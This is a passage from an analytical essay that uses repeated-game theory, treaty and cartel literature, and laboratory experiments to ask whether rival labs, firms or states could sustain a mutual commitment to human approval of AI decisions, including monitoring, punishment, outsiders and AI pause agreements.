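In another version there is no monitor, and each firm announces its own opinion of whether the others cheated. A firm's report affects only other firms' payoffs, so the firm has nothing to gain by lying. This works only with three or more firms, because a third firm has to tell which of the other two cheated.

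Having more parties can be an advantage. When there are only two and A is fined based on B's report, the money has to leave the pair, because B would have a reason to report falsely if it received the fine. With three, A can pay C instead, though B and C might agree to split the money.

Several observers can also correct one another's mistakes. In a group of six, five parties watch each member. Suppose each observer detects a breach 50% of the time and makes a false accusation 5% of the time. If the group required two accusations before acting, it would catch 81% of breaches and punish an innocent party only 2.3% of the time. These figures assume that the observers make errors independently, which they would not if, for example, all five relied on the same leaked document.

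Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how the accuracy of the reports affects how patient the parties must be, and how best to combine the reports. Their model is about disclosing cyberattacks, so it applies to human oversight by analogy. A public monitor has the advantage over pooled reports when rivals see very little of one another's internal decisions, because combining five guesses that are no better than chance gives a result that is no better than chance.

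### Why a larger group is more likely to forgive

A targeted punishment also has to be one that the others would carry out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, extends Farrell and Maskin's test of renegotiation to n countries. The punishment is again one round in which the offender complies alone. In the notation used here, each punisher gets b − (n − 1)H/n in that round. Forgiving the offender at once would give it 0, so the others prefer to punish only if

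n ≤ H/(H − b)

The limit is three parties when b is 1 and H is 1.5. With six parties, each of the five punishers would lose 0.25, so they would agree to forgive. Greater patience would not raise the limit, because the formula already assumes that the parties hardly discount the future.

| Total harm from a breach (H), with b = 1 | What the agreement is worth to each party per round | Largest group that would punish |
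|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 101 |

The agreements that would do the most good are therefore sustainable only among a few parties. Barrett concludes that nearly 200 countries can enforce full cooperation among themselves only when they have little to gain from it.

This pessimism depends on who decides whether to forgive. Suppose four of the six parties punish a breach by breaching themselves, while the offender and the fifth innocent party comply. Each punisher gets 0, as it would by forgiving, and a δ of 0.75 is enough to deter a breach. But the fifth party loses 1, so the five still forgive if they decide jointly, as Barrett assumes. The threat is more believable if the four can act without the fifth's consent.

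The limit also assumes that breaching is the only available punishment, so fines or cheap trade restrictions could get round it.

### Parties that stay outside

A state or firm may prefer never to join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. In a worked example of Barrett's model published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten identical countries can each reduce a shared pollutant. Those that sign choose the reductions that are best for the members as a group, while the others consider only their own benefit.

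| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With three members, an outsider gets 6,200. Joining would make it the fourth member and reduce its payoff to 5,600, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible improvement.

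The number of countries that join depends on the costs and benefits. The FAO lists versions of the model in which anywhere from none to all of them do. The more robust result is that the agreement adds little when many countries are involved. When a member leaves, the others respond only by reducing their own efforts to the level that is then best for them, and in a large group this is too mild to deter anyone from leaving.

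Later work relaxes these assumptions. Patient countries may stay in a large agreement if they believe that leaving would cause it to collapse, though the remaining members might prefer to continue without the country that left. *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) designs strategies for repeated games that address both free-riding and the temptation to renegotiate at once. Countries can also promise less, and *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that broad, shallow agreements can leave everyone better off than narrow, deep ones.

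Differences between countries are of limited help in sustaining a large agreement. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions form only if they include countries that contribute little. By analogy, an oversight commitment could attract many signatures from states with no advanced AI but change very few decisions.

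Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, are more hopeful. In their model, countries invest in clean technology but cannot specify these investments in a treaty. A country that expects to renegotiate soon invests too little, because the others will take advantage of what it has built. Long agreements avoid this problem, but only large coalitions sign them, so countries have a reason to join. Eichner finds that this effect disappears if countries can quickly install a cheap technology. For human oversight, the corresponding investment might be training skilled reviewers, which takes years. If a party could hire adequate reviewers within months, it would have little reason to want a long agreement.

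The effect of outsiders on a trigger strategy is easy to calculate. In the six-party example with visible breaches, suppose some of the six refuse to join and always breach:

| Parties outside the agreement | Lowest δ for the members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | None |

The members' temptation to break the agreement stays the same, but each has less to lose by breaking it, because the harm from outsiders continues either way. With two outsiders, the four members gain nothing from restraint.

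An agreement among a few parties can still be worthwhile if it includes those that do most of the harm. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends that only the twenty or so largest emitters negotiate climate limits. The equivalent for AI research would be an agreement among the leading laboratories. For loan decisions, the group would have to include most large banks, since a small bank can buy automated decisions too.

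### New laboratories and open-weight models

A new laboratory can weaken an agreement even if every original member keeps its promise. In the two-party running example, suppose an entrant that automates everything takes business worth 1 per round from each party that waits for human approval, but none from a party that automates. C falls from 3 to 2 while T and P stay at 5 and 1, so the lowest δ that sustains the agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If the entrant takes 2, mutual compliance is worth no more than mutual breach, and the agreement fails.

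The members could admit the newcomer on favourable terms, perhaps with an exemption for a few years, but this might encourage others to enter just to get one. Where competition law allows, the members could also refuse to buy from the newcomer or share infrastructure with it, but a company with its own chips and customers might not need their help.

Open-weight models create a different kind of outsider. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. A company that sells access through its own servers can keep logs or insert an approval step. Once users have downloaded a model, its developer can't see how they use it or recall it. A promise among developers therefore cannot guarantee human approval of decisions made with open-weight models.

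These users are too numerous and too hard to identify to become parties, and those who can start again under a new name have little reputation to protect. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies a loosely comparable case in which anonymous players meet at random and can erase evidence from their records. If these players live long enough and have a dominant action, such as breaching in a prisoner's dilemma, they almost always take it in every equilibrium.

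Open-weight models also help members cheat, since a bank could run one privately without leaving a record with an outside supplier. How much these models threaten an agreement depends on the decisions it covers. A thousand small firms that automate their hiring could together do as much harm as a large one. But small firms are much less of a threat to an agreement about nuclear weapons, which they do not have, or about the largest training runs, which they cannot afford.

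### Letting states bind their own firms

An agreement can cover many organisations while having only a few parties. Suppose the six parties are firms, three in one country and three in another. The two governments could make the agreement instead, and each could require its own firms to keep it.

When governments rather than firms decide whether to comply, the minimum discount factor that sustains the agreement falls from 0.60 to 0.33. A government that wants its whole industry to do well counts the harm its three firms do to each other by breaching, which each firm ignores. If it lets all three breach, it gains 0.75 in total for one round and then loses 1.5 in every later round.

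Within each country, the firms need no patience if the law deters breaches. If a regulator audits a quarter of firms each year and a breach is worth 0.75 to a firm, any fine above 3 deters it. The other government then has to check one regulator instead of three firms.

However, laws don't prevent every breach. If a country has 20 covered firms and each has a 2% chance of breaking the law in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 33%. A rival that treated every case as a breach by the state would soon end the agreement. The governments could instead promise to investigate and punish offenders. This promise would also be easier to monitor, because court cases and fines are usually public while a missing human approval is not.

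A government may also care mainly about its leading firm, perhaps because that firm supplies its armed forces or lobbies effectively. The firm gains 0.75 when it is allowed to breach and loses 0.5 per round under mutual breach. If the government counts only the firm's interests, the threshold returns to 0.60. The government can then breach without repealing anything, by giving the regulator too few inspectors or accepting weak evidence of human review. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary incompetence.

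Different parts of a government may disagree too. A foreign ministry might negotiate a commitment that the defence ministry regards as dangerous, and an intelligence agency might exempt its own systems without telling either. Firms have the same problem on a smaller scale when a manager rushing to meet a deadline breaks company policy by letting an AI agent approve its own work. Punishing the whole firm gives its directors a reason to prevent this, but it deters the manager only if the firm passes the punishment on.

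Firms can also move work abroad. A bank whose country requires human approval might buy automated decisions from a company in a country that does not. Barrett describes a similar risk that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would move to countries outside the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's members responded by restricting trade with non-members. Customs officers can stop chemicals at the border, but a loan decision sent as data is hard to stop, so the human approval requirement would have to apply to the bank that uses the decision.

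## Can the agreement last while AI keeps improving?

The folk theorem assumes that the parties face the same payoffs in every round. That assumption fits AI poorly, because the gain from removing human reviewers grows as AI improves relative to them. A party may also be unable to rehire the reviewers it dismisses, so a round of automated decisions can change every later round.

### A growing temptation

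The table shows how a rising T affects the patient party, whose yearly δ is 0.86, and the start-up, whose yearly δ is 0.56. C stays at 3 and P at 1. The last two columns give the longest time a rival can take to discover a breach and respond in kind if the agreement is to last.

| T | Lowest δ | Longest delay for the patient party | Longest delay for the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 4.5 years | 14 months |
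| 9 | 0.75 | 1.9 years | 6 months |
| 21 | 0.90 | 8 months | 2 months |

Inspections every two years might deter the patient party at first, but not once T reaches 9.

The threshold depends only on the size of T relative to C and P, so it would stay at 0.5 if AI made all the payoffs grow by 10% a year. The patient party would then act as if its δ were 0.94, because it would have more to lose later.

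A rise in T that everyone can foresee does more harm than the table suggests. Suppose T starts at 5 and goes up by 2 every year, while C and P stay the same. The patient party can resist a T of up to 15, and T exceeds that in the seventh year. If both parties know the agreement will collapse then, the last-round problem makes it fail at once, even though T is still low.

An unpredictable jump in T is less damaging. If T stays at 5 but could jump too high for the agreement to survive in any year, and both parties would see the jump when it happened, the risk just lowers δ. The patient party would still comply if the chance of a jump were below about 42% a year.

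A growing shared danger could offset the temptation to breach. Suppose T would be 21, but expected accidents lower each party's payoff by 8 in every round with a breach. T is then 13 and P is −7, so the lowest δ that sustains the agreement returns to 0.5. More capable AI may well be more dangerous, but the danger need not grow as fast as the temptation, and it could shrink if AI becomes more reliable.

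Better tools for reviewers improve human decisions, which raises C, and shrink the advantage of a rival that automates, which lowers T. If they raised C from 3 to 7 and cut T from 21 to 13, the threshold would again be 0.5. In the diagnosis trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians working with an AI came close to the AI's accuracy, but reviewers would need to keep up with each new model.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race between two firms in which restraint means advancing only as fast as safety research. When safety research speeds up, firms give up less by holding back, and restraint is possible under more conditions. But even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, it can still be an equilibrium for both to race. These results apply to human review only by analogy.

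Progress can also remove doubts that had encouraged restraint. Roussel and colleagues model two states and find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither state is sure there is a race to win. If so, each impressive new AI system could make a pause harder to sustain. They also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

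### A breach that nobody can punish

A threat of later punishment is useless if the breach leaves the rival unable to carry it out. Suppose A's breach has a chance w of giving A a decisive advantage, after which A gets T in every round whatever B does. Otherwise B retaliates and A gets P. A complies if

T − C ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(C − P) − w(T − P)]

In the running example, the patient party complies if w is at most about 42%, and the start-up complies only if w is at most 11%. If w is 50% or more, no δ is high enough to make a party comply, because a party that puts more weight on the future also puts more weight on the gains from dominating it.

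The likelihood of such an advantage is unclear. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) considers when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would become lasting economic dominance. Rivals can usually erase a lead through investment and imitation, but AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader's advantage reinforce itself.

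*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival with today's systems but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. With current cybersecurity, companies cannot prevent a determined state from stealing their models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI erode quickly. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 with about $6 million in training costs, compared with roughly $100 million for OpenAI. The $6 million understates what DeepSeek spent, because it leaves out earlier research and experiments. The example also involves a model that was already on sale. A rival would have less to imitate if the leader kept its best system secret and used it to build the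 next one.

A state that expects to lose for good can also do more than stop keeping humans in its own decisions. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that such states would consider sabotage and even military strikes. The prospect of such attacks might deter a breach that ordinary punishment could not, but the oversight commitment would then depend on a threat of war.

### Known and unknown end dates

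If both parties knew when one of them would gain a decisive advantage, that date would be the last round, and cooperation would unravel backwards from it. But they probably won't know the date. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes four phases of US–Chinese competition, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, and warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable.

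In theory, even slight uncertainty about a game's length can prevent unravelling. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that players can cooperate in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma if their knowledge of its length falls even slightly short of common knowledge. (Common knowledge means that each player knows the length, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.) Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, finds that cooperation can survive when each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end, even if the two deadlines are strongly correlated. By analogy, two laboratories that each have a private forecast of when AI will transform their industry might still cooperate, although these results don't show that they would choose to.

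In experiments, a known end reduces cooperation, though by less than the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas. Some games lasted exactly four rounds. Others had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, which also gives four rounds on average. In the fourth round, 10.6% of players cooperated if they knew it was the last, and 34.6% if the game might go on. Even in the first round, cooperation was lower with a known end (34.6%) than without one (46.2%).

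Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players learned to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. With experience they defected earlier, but this change could be very slow. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 games of ten rounds each over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier each day for about a week and then stabilised, with about 40% of players resisting the trend towards earlier defection.

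Two governments would not get 400 attempts at the same transition, so they might never learn to defect early by trial and error. But their analysts can work out the backward reasoning in advance, and they have far more at stake than the students did.

### How long could a pause hold?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan shows how progress could end an agreement even if the countries' payoffs never change. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, pause AI development for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day and the leader did nothing, the follower would catch up in 12 months.

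Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. One that started after two years would catch up in 5.74 months. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the programme and restart its own, even though its lead in capability has not changed. Gan calls this time the response window.

Each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at another 4. They share control equally unless one secretly advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The same method gives 3.2 for advancing alone (T), 1.0 for each country if both advance (P) and 0.6 for pausing alone (S), so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

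To deter a secret advance, the other country needs a high enough chance q of discovering it within the response window. If it does, it restarts development and the offender gets P. If it doesn't, the offender gets T. A country therefore complies if C ≥ qP + (1 − q)T, or

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

This is the basic trigger threshold with the detection probability in place of δ. In Gan's example it is 0.7/2.2, so about a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough.

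The cost of monitoring limits how much of it the countries will accept. If discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above 1.5, its gain from a mutual pause over a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two limits are equal when w is 6.89 months, the critical window. If the countries have less time than that, the monitoring they need costs more than they gain from the agreement.

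The threat to restart must also be credible. When a country discovers that the other has cheated, it can restart to regain its share of control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in expected harm to everything else the country values. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the country restarts. In other words, P is greater than S.

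| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so both countries accept the agreement through month 18.9 and refuse it afterwards. The date is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
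|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never holds |

If monitoring is cheap, the agreement does not collapse at month 31.8. After that, the leader's scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies.

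Nearly equal rivals have less time. Gan's original follower relies mostly on ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. A follower with equal compute and its own research catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with this follower possible at the start.

If the countries are equal in capability too, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day. An agreement can then begin only if a decisive advantage requires a lead of at least 6.89 months. If it requires a 12-month lead, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

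A more dangerous race can make the agreement harder to enforce. In the scenario behind Gan's example, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race safer. The agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

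Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. If T were 4 instead of 3.2, for example, the critical window would be 12.5 months, which is longer than the countries have even on the first day.

Deterrence is also a weak form of safety here, because a country that tries a secret advance, perhaps after misjudging the odds, still has a 68% chance of success. Spending everything the agreement is worth on monitoring would reduce this only to 51% at the start. The loss from being overtaken is another assumption. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, so the breach is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

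The game covers a single block of decisions between public reviews, and a country that cheats keeps cheating until the block ends. The game therefore leaves out the repeated punishments that support an ordinary trigger strategy. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, while false alarms and private evidence could make it harder.

Most importantly, Gan models a pause in capabilities, while an oversight commitment lets AI keep improving and restricts only which decisions it makes. The model therefore applies only by analogy. The response window here corresponds to the time from A's switch to automated decisions until B can no longer recover. Better AI probably shortens that time, because A's systems may already be drafting every decision, so A need only stop requiring approval. Better AI also raises T, which Gan holds constant. Both changes would make the agreement end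 sooner.

### When people cannot come back

Most theorems about games with changing payoffs apply only when one choice can do limited damage. In *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, Renault and Ziliotto (2014) note that the usual folk theorems for these games exclude any game that can end up permanently in one of several states with different payoffs. Patience may not help in the excluded games. Renault and Ziliotto give an example in which one player can get an average payoff of up to 0.5 if the discount factor δ is exactly a root of one half (0.5, about 0.71, about 0.79 and so on), but gets 0 for every δ in between, even those very close to 1.

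An organisation that removes people from its decisions might reach such a state as reviewers find other jobs, new staff never learn to decide without AI, and the organisation redesigns its work around speeds no person can match. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a broader form of lock-in. Each person who delegates to AI without checking may be acting sensibly, but together they lower the standards of checking everyone relies on, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

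Hila builds on the economist Brian Arthur's work on technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, so that even an inferior one can become hard to replace. Hila thinks institutional rules and communication between users can prevent this. The argument is conceptual, and Hila does not measure how quickly skills disappear or how long people would take to rebuild them.

Suppose A breaches and can never restore human review. In every later round, B gets 0 if it keeps human review and 1 if it automates, so it automates too. B has no temptation to forgive A, because A cannot offer to comply again. The threat of permanent breach is therefore more credible than if A could return, and the lowest δ that sustains the agreement is still 0.5. But the agreement also can't survive a mistake, because neither party can repair the damage if one manager's lapse spreads through the whole organisation.

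When removing reviewers is hard or impossible to reverse, B also loses more if it punishes A by removing B's own reviewers, especially if the evidence against A may be wrong. In the earlier example with an unreliable alarm and a δ of 0.9, a four-round punishment left honest parties with an average payoff of 2.73. The average falls to 2.62 if rebuilding the review teams takes three more rounds, and to 2.38 if the teams never return. The gentler punishment, in which A complies alone for a round, is impossible if A has no reviewers left.

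Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that reviewers become less vigilant and less expert as they rely on AI implies that C may decline even if both parties keep their promise. If C falls from 3 to 2, the lowest δ that can sustain the agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The parties could slow this decline by having reviewers regularly decide some cases without AI, which would also preserve the parties' ability to return to human review after a punishment. Decisions in those cases would be slower and perhaps worse.

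B might also keep automated systems on standby so that it can respond quickly if A breaches the agreement. This strengthens the deterrent, but it also lets B breach the agreement more quickly itself, and A cannot easily tell which purpose the systems serve. Gan's model has the same tension, because the growing stock of chips that speeds up a secret advance also helps a country that restarts.

An uncertain party does have one reason to comply with an oversight commitment, which is that delegation may be irreversible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, restraint is irreversible because a firm that stops development cannot restart it. A party that keeps its reviewers for another year can still dismiss them later, when it knows more about the risks. This option is worth most to a party that doubts its own estimates of T and P, and little to one that expects a rival to gain a decisive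 lead in the meantime.

### Reviewing the terms

If the temptation to cheat grows, the parties could ask less of each other. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, studied cartels whose members see the level of demand before they set prices. A firm gains more from undercutting the others during a boom, but the punishment costs it profits in later periods, when demand may be ordinary. The most profitable cartel therefore lowers its price during a large boom, just enough that no member gains by cheating. A cartel that can choose only between the monopoly price and full competition loses all its extra profit during a large boom, until demand falls again.

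Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement producers.

By analogy, suppose T is usually 5 but jumps unpredictably to 21 in one year out of five. For the patient party, the future of the full agreement is worth 12, which is less than the 18 it would gain by breaching when T is 21. If the parties suspend the commitment in those years, its future is still worth 9.6, enough to prevent breaches in ordinary years. They can do better by making a narrower promise for the years when T is 21. If keeping that promise is worth 2 to each party, the promise holds as long as breaching it gains no more than 10.8.

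The narrower promise should leave out decisions where the temptation is large and the shared danger is small. Suppose two laboratories promise human approval for both routine code changes and large training runs. C is 3 and P is 1 for each kind of decision, but T is 21 for code changes and 5 for training runs. If any breach ends the whole commitment, the lowest δ that can sustain it is (26 − 6)/(26 − 2), or 0.83. If the promise covers only training runs, the lowest δ is 0.5, so a start-up with a δ of 0.56 could keep it.

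Unlike the cartel's booms, however, AI's advantage over human reviewers may not be temporary. If each review released more decisions to AI until none remained, and everyone foresaw this, cooperation would unravel backward from the final review. The parties therefore need some decisions that they expect to keep for people indefinitely. The best candidates are those whose automation would greatly endanger both sides, since a rising T weakens the agreement less there.

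Reviews also create uncertainty. If reviews are yearly and the agreement ends when one fails, the patient party complies only if it thinks the next review has at most about a 42% chance of failing. With reviews every three years, the limit is about 65%, because each successful review protects a longer period of cooperation. But AI might change so much in three years that the old terms no longer work. The parties could keep the three-year interval and let either side call an early review if, for example, reviewers began to miss many more planted errors.

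After a successful review, the parties could also tighten the monitoring. In Gan's example, discovering a breach within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but after a year of compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. A fixed inspection schedule would then be too slow, even if inspectors followed it perfectly. Gan suggests a detection standard that becomes stricter over time or an earlier scheduled restart. For an oversight commitment, the parties could agree from the start that inspections will become more frequent as AI improves, so that neither can later demand concessions for accepting the increase.

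Whether the agreement lasts also depends on what happens when a review fails. If the commitment lapses unless both parties renew it, the last-round problem can return, and each party can seek better terms by threatening to let it expire. If the old terms continue until both accept new ones, no review date is automatically the last round. A party can still breach if the old terms have become too burdensome, so this rule can only give the parties more time to negotiate.

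## What do experiments and past agreements show?

The thresholds in earlier sections apply to parties that calculate correctly. Real people misjudge their interests and distrust each other, so we also need evidence of how they behave. Nobody has tested an oversight commitment directly. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games, cartels and arms control.

### People playing repeated dilemmas

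Economists pay people to play a prisoner's dilemma that may end at random after each round. A 10% chance of ending gives a δ of 0.9. When a game ends, each player starts another with a new partner.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. People hardly responded to δ in their first game but responded strongly after some practice. Putting the running payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) into the survey's regressions gives these estimates of how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game:

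| δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (the patient party) | 58% | 61% | 73% |
| 0.56 (the start-up) | 52% | 46% | 48% |
| 0.20 | 46% | 28% | 20% |

Experiments from the 1970s and 1980s found only a weak effect of δ, probably because each person played only one game under each set of conditions. Rival states would be making their first oversight commitment, so the first column may be the better guide to their behavior, although they have advisers and a history of other agreements.

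The survey also supports the stricter threshold, which accounts for the risk of complying alone. By the fifteenth game, 63% of people cooperated in the first round when δ was above that threshold, compared with 20% when it was below. When δ was between the ordinary threshold and the stricter one, people cooperated about as rarely as in a game with only one round. The start-up's δ of 0.56 is in this range, between its thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6.

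Cooperation can fail even when δ is above the stricter threshold. In two experiments, δ was 0.875, which was above that threshold in both, but 86% of people cooperated in the first and only about a third in the second. The payoffs differed mainly in how much a player lost by cooperating alone, compared with mutual breach. Scaled to the running example, that loss was less than 1 in the first experiment and 7 in the second. This is good evidence for protecting parties that comply alone.

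Dal Bó and Fréchette predict cooperation better from how much trust it requires. The patient party needs very little trust in its rival, while the start-up needs much more. In the experiments, cooperation was common only where players needed little trust. Experience also affected trust. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner, usually a stranger, if their last partner had opened by cooperating. By analogy, a government that has seen other promises about AI fail may be less willing to try a new one, even with a different rival.

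Other experiments in the survey bear on how to design an agreement. When players could pay to punish each other, they cooperated more but earned no more on average, and those who cooperated without punishing did best. In another experiment, players could choose a "somewhat" cooperative option, which theories of renegotiation predicted they would prefer, but few chose it and most either cooperated fully or defected. A narrower oversight commitment may be easier to sustain in theory, but this result suggests that parties may not settle on a compromise just because it is stable.

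All these players were individuals, mostly students, playing for small sums with a payoff table in front of them. Their behaviour is useful evidence about which conditions help, but very weak evidence of what percentage of governments would comply.

### When players see only part of what happened

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three kinds of monitoring in otherwise identical games. The 206 participants played with a δ of 0.9. Under perfect monitoring, they saw each other's choices. In the other two versions, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other's choice.

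| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public, with errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private, with errors | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four games of each session. Private monitoring did no worse than perfect monitoring, even though in theory it makes cooperation much harder. Public signals with errors produced more cooperation over all rounds than perfect information did.

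People coped with the errors by becoming more lenient. With private signals, many waited for two or three bad reports in a row before they punished. With public signals, they were also more willing to resume cooperation after punishing. Permanent punishment after the first bad public signal would have kept only 37% of the possible gain from cooperating. The experiment therefore supports waiting before punishing and limiting punishments when evidence is poor.

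But the conditions favored cooperation. The payoffs put the ordinary threshold at 0.26 and the stricter one at 0.42, both far below the δ of 0.9, and the signals were right nine times out of ten. Participants also saw the complete record of choices and signals after each game, so they could learn how often they had wrongly accused someone, which rival laboratories might never find out.

Less accurate signals do much more damage. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama with private signals and a δ of 0.967. When the signals were 90% accurate, 78% of people cooperated in the first round. At 60% accuracy, 44% did, about the same as the survey's estimate for a one-round game. Great patience did not make up for weak evidence, which is consistent with Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit. An outsider judging whether a reviewer read a file is probably closer to 60% accuracy than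 to 90%.

Knowing who cheated also helps. Camera and Casari had people play in groups of four, in changing pairs. By the last game, people cooperated more when they could see what each named player had done than when they saw the same actions without names. When names were visible, third parties punished defectors, but less reliably than victims did. The share who cooperated was 89% if a new partner had just cooperated with somebody else and 62% if that partner had just defected. It fell to 40% among people who had been the victim themselves.

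Groups cooperated less when members knew only what had happened in their own pairings. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment with groups of six and fourteen, cooperation fell to the level expected if the game were played only once, although in theory it could have survived. This supports having inspectors who name the party that breached.

### Promises to an AI partner

An unenforceable declaration might still help if it makes the other side more confident. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested this in *Playing Against the Machine* with 234 people and a δ of 0.8. Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Each played seven games.

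Without communication, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One conversation with the AI before each game raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%. When two people could talk before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who talked with the AI, but this gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

Participants almost always kept a promise to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. That fits Farrell and Maskin's doubt about punishments that both sides would rather skip. Cooperation lasted despite the weak threats partly because the AI cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so people seldom had a reason to punish.

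A rival state would be a less reassuring partner, and it could breach in secret, whereas these players saw every choice. The experiment shows that talk can move people from mutual breach to cooperation when both outcomes are equilibria and everyone can see the others' choices. It is much weaker evidence that a declaration would keep a party to an agreement when nobody can see what it does.

People do not always treat machines so well. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) ran games without conversation with 1,847 people online, at a δ of 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. At all three levels, participants cooperated less with an algorithm that copied human behaviour than with other people, and least with one designed to maximise its own earnings. Without being given the theory, the profit-maximising algorithm learned to open with cooperation only when δ was above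 the stricter threshold, which was 0.58 in these games. Because it had trained against an imitation of ordinary players, this result suggests that the threshold reflects a real risk in dealing with people and is not just a theoretical convention.

### Falling behind in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked 338 people to run imaginary companies that competed in pairs to develop a technology. In every round, each company chose Safe, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and earned it more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and if the two tied, each won 50.

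A winner, or a company that tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The rules imply these expected payoffs in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

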